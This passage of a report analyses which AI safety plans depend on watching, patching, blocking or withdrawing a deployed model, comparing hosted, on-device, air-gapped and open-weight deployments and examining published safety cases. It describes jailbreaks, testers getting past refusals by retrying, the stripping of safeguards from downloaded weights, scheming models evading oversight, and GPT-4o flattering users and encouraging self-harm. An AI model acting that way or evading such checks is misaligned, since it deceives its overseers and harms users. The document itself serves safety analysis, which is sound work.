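# Which AI Safety Strategies Depend on Monitoring and Patching After Deployment

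## What it takes to watch, change and withdraw a deployed model

AI companies do much of their safety work after releasing a model. Staff and software monitor how people use it, block some requests and answers, correct faults as they are found, and withdraw a version if correction is not enough. Engineers have maintained ordinary software this way for decades, but AI models need it more because testing before release leaves much unknown. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and users will try things that no tester thought of. Many safety plans therefore include a step to be carried out after a problem appears.

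A company needs access to a deployed model to observe it in use, block its outputs or actions, change it, or withdraw it. A company that runs the model on its own servers has that access. One that has published the model for anyone to download has mostly given it up, and one that has installed the model in a car or on a customer's isolated network is somewhere in between.

### One request through a hosted model

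A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a current model has billions of them. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer (the organisation that trained it) or a contracted provider controls. Users send requests and receive answers without having access to the file.

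Suppose a user asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. The request first goes to a classifier, a program (often a smaller language model) that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. If the classifier scores the request as dangerous enough, the system refuses it and the main model never receives the text. Otherwise the main model either answers or refuses, since developers also train models to refuse such requests. A second classifier checks the model's output and can cut it off. If the model is working as an agent, running commands or sending messages for the user, the developer can put the same kind of check before every action.

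Meanwhile the system logs the request, the answer and the classifiers' scores. Software searches the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one customer spreading an attack over forty harmless-looking questions, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, who can suspend the account. Engineers then use the case to repair the system. They may retrain a classifier, fine-tune the model, or go back to an earlier version while they work out what went wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same tools for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It also mentions identity checks on customers, without which a suspended user can come back under another name.

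In this example, the developer observes the model through classifiers, logs and reviewers. Blocking means refusing a request, interrupting an answer or suspending an account. Changing means patching either the model's weights or the checks around them. Withdrawing means rollback to an earlier version or recall, which removes a version from use altogether. These powers depend on one another. A developer who cannot observe the model has to wait for a researcher, a journalist or the police to report a fault before starting a repair. A developer who can write a patch but cannot deliver it cannot change the deployed model.

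A developer that hosts its model can repair it for every user at once, because there is in effect only one copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

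### Where the powers go when the model leaves the developer's servers

Some customers want to run a closed model on their own machines. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual motives as control over sensitive data, compliance with regulation, speed, and less dependence on outside suppliers. In the strictest version, the servers are air-gapped, meaning they have no physical connection to outside networks and a person has to carry all data in or out. The developer of a model on such servers cannot see requests, block them, or send a patch over a network.

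Yet almost all the powers to control the model remain. The operator, the body that runs the model, can read all the logs, run classifiers, suspend an employee's account and switch the model off. Only repairs to the weights still need the developer, who has to supply a new version for the operator to install. The main loss is that the developer's staff, who know what an attack on this model looks like, no longer see the logs that would show one.

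When a model runs inside a phone, vehicle or robot, its maker may be able to change it without being able to watch how people use it. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Nano runs within Android on phones such as the Pixel 8 Pro. Apple runs its models on iPhones, iPads and Macs where it can, and sends heavier requests to a private cloud. Keeping data on the device is one reason to build such products, so the maker often gives up observing what people type. It can still ship checks with the software, and can update the model once the device is online and the user accepts the update. Apple's ability to watch and change the model can therefore differ between two requests from the same phone, depending on whether the phone can handle each one alone.

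Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these four losses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, and describes them as permanent. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it can be weak protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

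When a model's weights are open, these powers often pass to someone other than the developer. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies. For example, the research group Epoch AI lists a version of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that is hosted by Fireworks. Fireworks can log, filter or drop its own copy. Moonshot can't do any of this to Fireworks's copy, and neither company can reach a copy on a private machine. A person who runs the model privately is both operator and user, so they hold all four powers but may not want to use them against themselves. Some operators choose open weights for this independence. AISI lists the fact that no provider can alter or discontinue the model as a benefit, and a hospital that has spent a year validating one version has good reason to want that.

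### Connectivity and cooperation

"Offline" covers a wide range of arrangements. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) sorts them into five regimes, C0 to C4. The scheme is a proposal, not an established standard, but it is convenient because it ties each regime to how updates arrive.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
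|---|---|---|---|
| C0: cloud-connected | Persistent broadband | In the cloud, or partly on the device | Continuously, under the provider's management |
| C1: edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but speed or privacy favours local computing | Locally, with the cloud as fallback | Through frequent synchronisation |
| C2: offline-capable | Works offline, connects periodically | Locally | In scheduled windows |
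| C3: disconnected, controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Locally | As signed files over controlled channels or media, including approved one-way links |
| C4: air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Locally, with everything installed in advance | By hand, with verification before activation |

A signed file carries cryptographic proof of who issued it. C0 and C1 may have the same outside connection and differ only in where the model runs, so the regimes are not ordered purely by connectivity. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also use "air-gapped" strictly, so a site with a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, counts as C3.

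A remote developer loses these powers at different points along this range. It starts to lose sight of requests at C1, where the device handles many of them alone. The ability to patch lasts longer. A C2 device receives the repair when it next synchronises and runs the faulty version until then. At a C3 site with an inward one-way link, the developer can still change the model but cannot observe it at all. At C4, someone has to physically carry in every change. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis put more weight on on-site records, and on whether an auditor can trust them, as the model becomes harder to observe from outside. They also tried out some local checks and update procedures on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

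Whatever their connectivity, operators may be cooperative and keep the safeguards in place, or adversarial and want them removed. The crew of a naval vessel may run an approved model at C4 and still follow every instruction in the manual. A fraudster with downloaded weights may have fast broadband, but that doesn't help the developer, because nothing makes the fraudster's copy report back.

If the operator is cooperative but offline, the problems are mostly in engineering and staffing, such as where to keep the logs, who reads them, and how to deliver patches. If the operator is adversarial, a safety plan should not rely on any safeguard the operator can switch off. Many real operators will probably fall between the two, willing to cooperate but without anyone who has time to read logs. Users should be considered separately from operators, because a cooperative operator's filters still work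 against a hostile employee who does not control the server.

### Testing a safety plan by removing a power

One way to test how far a safety plan depends on the four powers is to remove one and check whether the plan's conclusion still follows. A developer might argue that users will find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse, but that the company will spot each one in its logs and close it within a week, before anyone can do serious damage. Without the power to observe, the developer doesn't know that the jailbreak exists. Without the power to change the model, the developer knows about the jailbreak but can't close it. Blocking might substitute for a patch for a while, if the company can suspend the accounts involved. Without the power to withdraw the model, the argument still holds as long as patches work, but it doesn't cover a fault that no patch can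 repair.

A developer might argue that a model knows too little chemistry to help a poisoner, even after the developer fine-tuned it to do so. If that fine-tuning was as thorough as an attacker's would be, the conclusion holds even if the developer has none of the four powers. The argument may be wrong for other reasons, but it does not depend on anyone watching the model after deployment.

This audit test also needs to identify who holds each power. On an air-gapped network, the jailbreak argument might still hold if the operator searches its own logs and tells the developer what it finds, but the argument then depends on a new premise, that the operator is diligent. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, should state this premise. Otherwise, the plan can look as if it applies to any deployment when it applies only to hosted ones.

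### How well anyone monitors hosted models today

Removing a power shows whether a plan needs it, but not how well its holder uses it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied what hinders the monitoring of AI systems after deployment in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US standards agency NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They first drafted categories from 23 papers that described real monitoring or advanced ways of measuring systems in use. In April and May 2025, they held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same categories.

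The result is six kinds of monitoring, which check whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. Plans to catch jailbreaks or hostile users rely mainly on security monitoring. Plans to catch a model that has started to misbehave rely partly on checking that the system still works as intended.

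The difficulties Rao and colleagues collected are basic. Participants reported that they had no common standards to monitor against. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another did not know what the plan was once an anomaly turned up. The literature also describes human reviewers who may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems, and the lack of a central body to which companies can report serious flaws. Most of these difficulties also affect companies with servers, staff and a network connection, not just disconnected systems.

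One participant asked how to conduct monitoring "in an air-gapped, secure environment". Rao and colleagues list the question under the concern that monitoring may itself infringe security and privacy. A full log of what people ask on a classified network would itself need to be protected. On information sharing, they note that a developer learns how customers use a model only if the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. Activity logs may also contain personal data that the law forbids the deployer to share without consent.

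This evidence is qualitative, drawn from workshop notes and a selected literature. It shows which difficulties practitioners run into, but not how often monitoring misses problems. Still, a plan that assumes monitoring is reliable, even for a hosted model, assumes more than these practitioners could confirm.

### How capable locally run models are in late 2026

In measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. The loss of the four powers therefore matters more than it would if only weak models ran outside their developers' control.

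AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. One attempt at the long exercise cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly.

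Other measurements are close to this. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, completed in July 2026, also rates the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that lag for the later GLM-5.3. For capabilities in general, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate.

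Open models can be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, before Moonshot released its weights, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That gap and AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag can both be right, because two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not treat its estimate as a forecast of when open models will make the same jump.

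Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts their lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers tuning their models to the public tests could explain the difference. But a model that is some months behind can still do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

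Some open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is more than a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip holds. The strongest open models are several times larger and need a server. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run smaller models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The group warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

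More recent scores suggest that the estimate still roughly holds. A Qwen model from Alibaba with 35 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes when stored at four bits per weight, which fits on such a card, although Huang and colleagues warn that this compression can weaken the safeguards trained into a model. The Qwen model scored 144.9 on Epoch's general capability index in February 2026, a level the best closed models had reached eleven months earlier, around the end of March 2025. The score's range is 141 to 151, so the true lag could be anything from about half a year to fourteen months. Models that run on phones are further behind. Gemini Nano comes in versions of 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues note that models light enough for a device typically perform worse than the best ones in the cloud.

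## Safety cases that count on fast repair

A company whose model could help a criminal may still want to release it with safeguards. Test results alone don't settle whether it should, so developers write safety cases to explain why those results mean the model is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, car making and other hazardous industries also use them.

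Safety cases for AI models often allow for faults that the developer expects to find and repair after release. Such a case may not hold for a model on a disconnected machine, depending on which of its claims rely on those repairs.

### Claims, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the paper's example means that the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. The argument breaks this objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or records of procedures, supports the smallest claims. The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds, including the safeguards, who has access, and any assumptions. The developer usually writes the case,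 an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides whether to allow the release.

The same paper sketches the scope of a safety case for a typical hosted model. Users reach the model through an API, a connection through which outside software sends requests to the developer's servers, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff. The scope also allows for a year of improvements to prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements have used up this allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. A developer that hosts the model can tell when further training has used up the allowance, because that training happens on its servers. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model past the allowance without telling the developer.

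When an objective depends on several claims, all of them have to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for a fragment of a safety case about hacking, which had seven components. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. If confidence in one component fell to 50 per cent and the other six stayed at 99.3 per cent, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 48 per cent. This calculation treats the components as independent, and a case with several separate arguments for the same claim would support higher confidence. But a claim about repair is often necessary for the conclusion.

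### An example case for a hosted assistant

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer's tests show that its model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous and must argue that safeguards keep the risk below a threshold, T. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as a project on which such a person spends more than two weeks.

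The developer uses six safeguards. The right-hand column applies the four powers to each.

| Safeguard | How it works | Powers needed after release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to refuse requests that would help with the harm | None, provided nobody retrains the model |
| Identity checks | Customers prove who they are, so a banned user can't easily return | Blocking |
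| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs stop harmful requests and answers and log each incident | Observing, blocking |
| Bans and reports to the authorities | Repeated suspicious requests lead to suspension and then a ban; staff report the worst cases | Observing, blocking |
| Jailbreak bounty | The developer pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them | Observing, through outsiders |
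| Patching | The developer trains the model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks and updates them every 24 hours | Observing, changing |

Refusal training is the only one of these measures that is distributed with the weights. A developer could also run a bug bounty for an open-weight model, but it could not repair the reported faults in existing copies.

To measure the other safeguards, the developer hires a red team to try to break them. Experts first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. The testers try to get answers using any wording they like, and each answer receives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). A curve for each tester then shows how many requests they got fulfilled against the time they spent evading safeguards.

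Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures them separately. During the main test, testers learn when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds time to their score. A second team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The testers earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the company, since owning shares might tempt them to try less hard.

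An uplift model then converts time into expected harm. It uses two curves. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time t on it. The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how long novices are prepared to keep going. Experts also estimate the number of attempts per year, a, and the damage per success, D. The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

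The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how long people persist. The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the assistant (p_none) and for an assistant without safeguards (p_pre), and derives it for the assistant with safeguards (p_post). The uplift is the risk that the safeguarded assistant adds:

U = R_post − R_none

The red team's results determine p_post. If a novice makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra time E(r), so

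p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice facing safeguards can therefore reach the same chance of success as one who faces none, but it takes longer, and many will give up first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all novices give up after 30 days and half after 90. Their chance of success grows by 0.01 percentage points a day without the assistant and by 0.05 points with an unguarded one. The average chance of success is then 0.6 per cent without the assistant and 3 per cent with it, an uplift of 2.4 points. Now suppose that novices using a safeguarded assistant spend two days evading the safeguards for every day of useful work. Their chance grows a third as fast as with the unguarded assistant, so the average falls to 1 per cent and the uplift to 0.4 points.

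The developer tests all this before release and does not deploy if the estimated risk is above T. It also keeps the red team working after deployment, because a large number of users may find jailbreaks that a small team missed. If the forecast rises towards T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and then someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for any question. The risk took three months to cross the threshold in the example run, because a long project takes time even with an unrestricted model. The researchers describe the one-month limit as arbitrary and the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They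 also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days.

### Testing the claims one by one

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above T. Three claims support it. C1 is that the only serious danger is the help it gives novices along the one pathway studied. C2 is that the risk along that pathway stays below T if the safeguards and procedures are in place. C3 is that the safeguards stay in place. C2 depends on quick correction (C2.1), on tests that give a cautious forecast one month ahead (C2.2), and on that forecast being below T (C2.3).

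C2.1 is the claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month. This requires the power to observe, so that the correction can start, and the power to change, block or withdraw, so that it can be completed. The evidence offered is the developer's own written policy. A record of past repair times would be stronger, though Clymer and colleagues do suggest that developers practise with drills. On an air-gapped network, the claim also depends on the operator, who has to notice the fault and report it. The developer then has to write the patch, and someone has to carry it in and install it, all within the month. The claim is false for a downloaded model, because a corrected file doesn't change the copies people already have.

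The 24-hour updates set a much shorter deadline. Experts in the example judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that lasts one day yields about three useful answers. The same jailbreak could yield 90 on a device updated every 30 days, about 270 at a disconnected site updated quarterly, and an unlimited number on a private copy. A slower schedule needs a new red-team test because the original test measured evasion effort under fast patching. The system in that test applied patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever came first.

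C2.2.2 is the claim that the separate tests of bans and patching are cautious. Bans may work better on a company's own network than on a public service, because an employer knows its staff and a banned employee can't easily come back under another name. Bans have this advantage only if the operator reads its logs. They don't work against someone running a private copy, who has no account to lose.

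With private copies, E(r) also changes shape. On a hosted service, evasion keeps taking time because each ban or patch forces the novice to start again. With downloaded weights, the novice only has to remove the safeguards once, or find a copy from which someone else has removed them. If this takes one day in the invented example above, the average chance of success rises to 2.95 per cent and the uplift to 2.35 points, almost as much as with no safeguards. The uplift would be smaller if equally capable open models were already available, since novices would have that help anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for this comparison with what already exists.

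C2.2.4 is the claim that the forecast covers the worst case, in which safeguards suddenly stop working, for at least the next month. Such a forecast can be correct even if nobody has access to the model, but one month is enough only if someone can act at the end of it. In the simulation, the risk keeps climbing after the safeguards fail and levels off above the threshold. If nobody could correct the model, the developer would have to show that this final level is acceptable, which it isn't in the example.

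C3, the claim that the safeguards stay in place, rests partly on the statement that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove them. That statement is reasonable for a hosted model. A cooperative operator with its own copy can remove the safeguards but has promised not to, so C3 then depends on the contract and on the operator's security. Once the weights are public, many people can remove the safeguards and some of them want to.

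Clymer and colleagues disclose the example's dependence on hosting by limiting it to safeguards on assistants that people use through an API. They leave aside the argument that open-weight models might make up for their dangers by helping society defend itself. The dependence would go unstated if someone applied the conclusion elsewhere, for example if a developer published the weights a year later and cited the old case as proof that the model's risks are low. Buhl and colleagues' rules for scope would prevent this. Under those rules, developers would state whether they will release the weights and which changes in access would require an updated case.

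### What a longer exposure costs

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the speed of repair can matter. Suppose a safeguard fails at the end of month 3, and the failure adds 0.9 units of risk for every month it lasts. A unit could be a million dollars of expected damage. If the developer fixes the fault after one month, the failure adds 0.9 units in total. If nobody can patch the model and people use it until the end of month 36, the failure lasts 33 months and adds 29.7 units.

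| Deployment | Time from failure to correction | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 1 month | 0.9 units |
| Devices that all receive the patch late | 3 months | 2.7 units |
| Devices of which a tenth never receive it | 1 month for most, 33 months for the rest | 3.78 units |
| Model that nobody can patch | 33 months | 29.7 units |

In the third row, the tenth of devices that never update account for nearly four fifths of the added risk, assuming risk is spread evenly over all devices. An average update time would not show this. Slow detection matters as much as slow delivery. If a fault on an isolated network takes six months to detect and another month to repair, it adds 6.3 units of risk, even though the engineers were as quick as in the first row.

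To limit the total to the same 0.9 units, the developer of the unpatchable model would need safeguards whose failure adds about 0.027 units a month instead of 0.9, or whose chance of failing is 33 times lower. The developer would have to show this through tests before release.

The true ratio could be well above or below 33, because the constant rate is a simplification. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk builds up after the jailbreak appears, so an early repair prevents more harm than a constant rate implies. On the other hand, people may stop using an old model long before month 36, or newer models may offer the same dangerous help.

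### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

The example case uses one of four kinds of safety argument that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. The paper illustrates them with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't yet walk (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). Or the owner may rely on the word of a good security firm (deference). The table shows how well each argument works outside the developer's servers.

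| Argument | Claim about the model | Offline, with a cooperative operator | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't cause the harm in any realistic setting | Holds | Holds if the tests covered modified versions and left a wide margin |
| Control | It can't cause the harm under the restrictions around it | Holds if the operator runs the restrictions | Fails, because users can remove the restrictions |
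| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but reliably won't | May hold for an unmodified copy | Fails for modified copies |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | Depends on whether they judged this setting | Depends on whether they judged modified copies |

In an inability argument, a red team first lists ways that people or the model itself could cause the harm if the model had no restrictions. Because trying these would be dangerous, the team designs safer stand-in tasks, such as answering questions about weapons development. The developer then fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of those tasks. If the model still fails, and the stand-ins are easier than the real tasks, it is too weak to cause the harm.

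The argument doesn't hold for public weights without the fine-tuning. A model may fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer, and further training can remove the refusal. Published examples sometimes mix the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample argument that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", but then cites training that makes the model refuse. That training is evidence about the version tested, but it is little evidence of what the model could do after retraining.

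Even with fine-tuning, two steps in the 2024 account depend on the developer's control over the model. The model has to stay incapable throughout the deployment window, the period the safety case covers, although people may modify it. The red team also has to keep up with scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools. The account proposes monitoring as one solution for both steps, and for scaffolding it adds withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous. It notes that both monitoring and withdrawal require secure weights. The alternative is a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. This is the only option for a public model, but such a model's deployment window has no end, so a margin that covers one year of progress will eventually run out.

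The inability argument holds up best without the four powers, but it applies to fewer models as they become more capable. The paper rates it as strong for weak models and poorly suited to powerful ones. In hacking, it may already no longer apply to the strongest open models, since Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

A safety case can also be called an inability case and still depend on monitoring. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of that case that took about four person-months. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human, because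 ordinary oversight stops less skilled people from doing severe damage. If nobody is overseeing the model, it needs no stealth, and this part of the argument fails. DeepMind limited the case to the model's use inside the company, so the conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a model running elsewhere.

The reviewers doubted the premise even with oversight in place. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, without any stealth. The reviewers also found that the case did not specify how long it was valid, define the system beyond "the AI model", or specify which staff would use it. They could not establish whether DeepMind intended the case as research, which is possible, or as the basis for a release decision. Still, a reader would need these details before applying the conclusion to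 another deployment.

Control arguments list secure weights as a prerequisite, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the restrictions. They suit an air-gapped site with a diligent operator, who can run the monitors, sandboxes and other control measures locally. But they also depend on what happens after an alarm. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first serious attempt to cause a catastrophe that it catches. If each attempt is caught with probability P(caught) and succeeds with probability P(succeeds), the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is

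P(succeeds) / (P(caught) + P(succeeds))

If a monitor catches 95 per cent of a model's attempts and the other 5 per cent succeed, the chance of any success is 5 per cent, provided that the first catch leads someone to withdraw the model or change it so that the attempts stop. If nobody withdraws or changes the model, the chance of at least one success over twenty independent attempts is about 64 per cent. The paper warns that attempts aren't really independent, since a system might learn from those that go unnoticed. The example still shows why a good monitor is worth much less when nobody can act on what it finds.

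Trustworthiness arguments also require secure weights. They rest on extensive tests of behaviour and the claim that the model will keep behaving the same way in use. An operator who does not modify the model could rely on such an argument without a live connection, but some of the measures that support it are harder to apply offline. The paper suggests widening deployment gradually so that developers notice if misbehaviour becomes more frequent, which requires them to observe the model in use. It also suggests locking users out for longer after each failed jailbreak. People running a private copy face no lockout, so they can repeat a request until it works, as AISI's testers did with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

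The 2024 account does not list secure weights as a prerequisite for deference, but deference still depends on them indirectly, because the AI advisers must themselves be trustworthy, which requires securing their weights. The advisers' judgement also covers only the deployment they considered. If they approved a hosted model because of its monitors, their approval does not cover a downloaded copy. If they approved the model even for people who would retrain it, they must have had grounds to think it incapable of serious harm, and the case again depends on inability.

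### Safety cases that change after release

Because new jailbreaks and capabilities keep appearing, several researchers want developers to update the safety case during deployment. Buhl and colleagues recommend tracking the figures its claims rely on. If a developer estimated before release that its model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, it should measure the actual share afterwards. The developer should also revise the safety case when a new jailbreak appears or the model's abilities improve greatly.

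Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated version in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the system links claims to live measurements, so that when the deployed model changes, it identifies which parts of the argument need revision. Cârlan's team tried it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) extends the idea to autonomous systems in general, combining monitoring, updating the argument and renewing the evidence in one process.

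Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked through the mathematics for a driving system that detects traffic cones. From r successful and s failed observations they calculate three numbers that add up to one:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of about 0.956 in the claim that the detector works well enough, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. Some uncertainty is then added by hand, because the test data may not match real roads. During driving, a monitor records a violation whenever the detector misses more than a set share of nearby cones. Periods without violations slowly raise confidence in the claim, and a violation lowers it at once.

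When a system goes offline and observations stop, r and s are both zero, so under this scheme the new evidence consists entirely of uncertainty, and the missing reports don't count as favorable evidence. But adding pure uncertainty to the old estimate doesn't change it. The safety case would still show last month's confidence, with no indication that the reports had stopped. Herd and colleagues mention reducing the weight of old evidence when measurements arrive only occasionally, and a model on an isolated network would need something similar.

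The method was tested only in a simulator, which records where every cone is. A real car has no such record, and neither does a company trying to count the harmful answers its classifiers missed. Live measurements therefore depend on a reliable way to recognise failures, as well as on a connection.

The ability to update a dynamic safety case and the ability to repair the model often go together, but an organization can have the first without the second. An operator might collect the measurements and update the argument on site, but be unable to repair the weights. If the case no longer held, the operator would know and could switch the model off. The publisher of an open-weight model could withdraw its safety case when new evidence appeared, but this would not stop any of the copies already running.

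Hosting can also make a safety case out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many products depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The product's owner then has a safety case for a version that no longer exists. An operator with its own copy avoids this problem and may accept slower repairs in return, if the tests were good enough and someone on site can stop the model.

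Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In their view, most published cases are based on the developer having found nothing wrong when testing the model for release. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start by identifying hazards, eliminate them where possible, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. They want this process to continue until the system goes out of service.

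This criticism only partly fits the misuse example. That case extends through deployment, with continuous red-teaming and a deadline for repairs. But it starts with a dangerous model and barely addresses whether the developer could have trained a less dangerous one. The choice of how to train the model matters most when nobody will be able to patch it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, for instance, requires no later access to the model.

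The rest of the engineers' advice is harder to apply to open weights. A nuclear plant's safety case covers shutting the plant down at the end of its life, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't shut down the copies people have downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel and of the documentation published with the weights as especially important, because the developer can't revoke a release.

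## Incident response, recall and the laws that require them

A safety case that relies on repairs needs people who are ready to make them. Software companies call this work incident response. Staff notice a problem, limit the damage, repair the fault and restore the service. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts this practice to AI models. Tests before release may miss a dangerous ability, or people may later find ways to get more out of a released model, for instance by giving it tools or running it in a loop as an agent.

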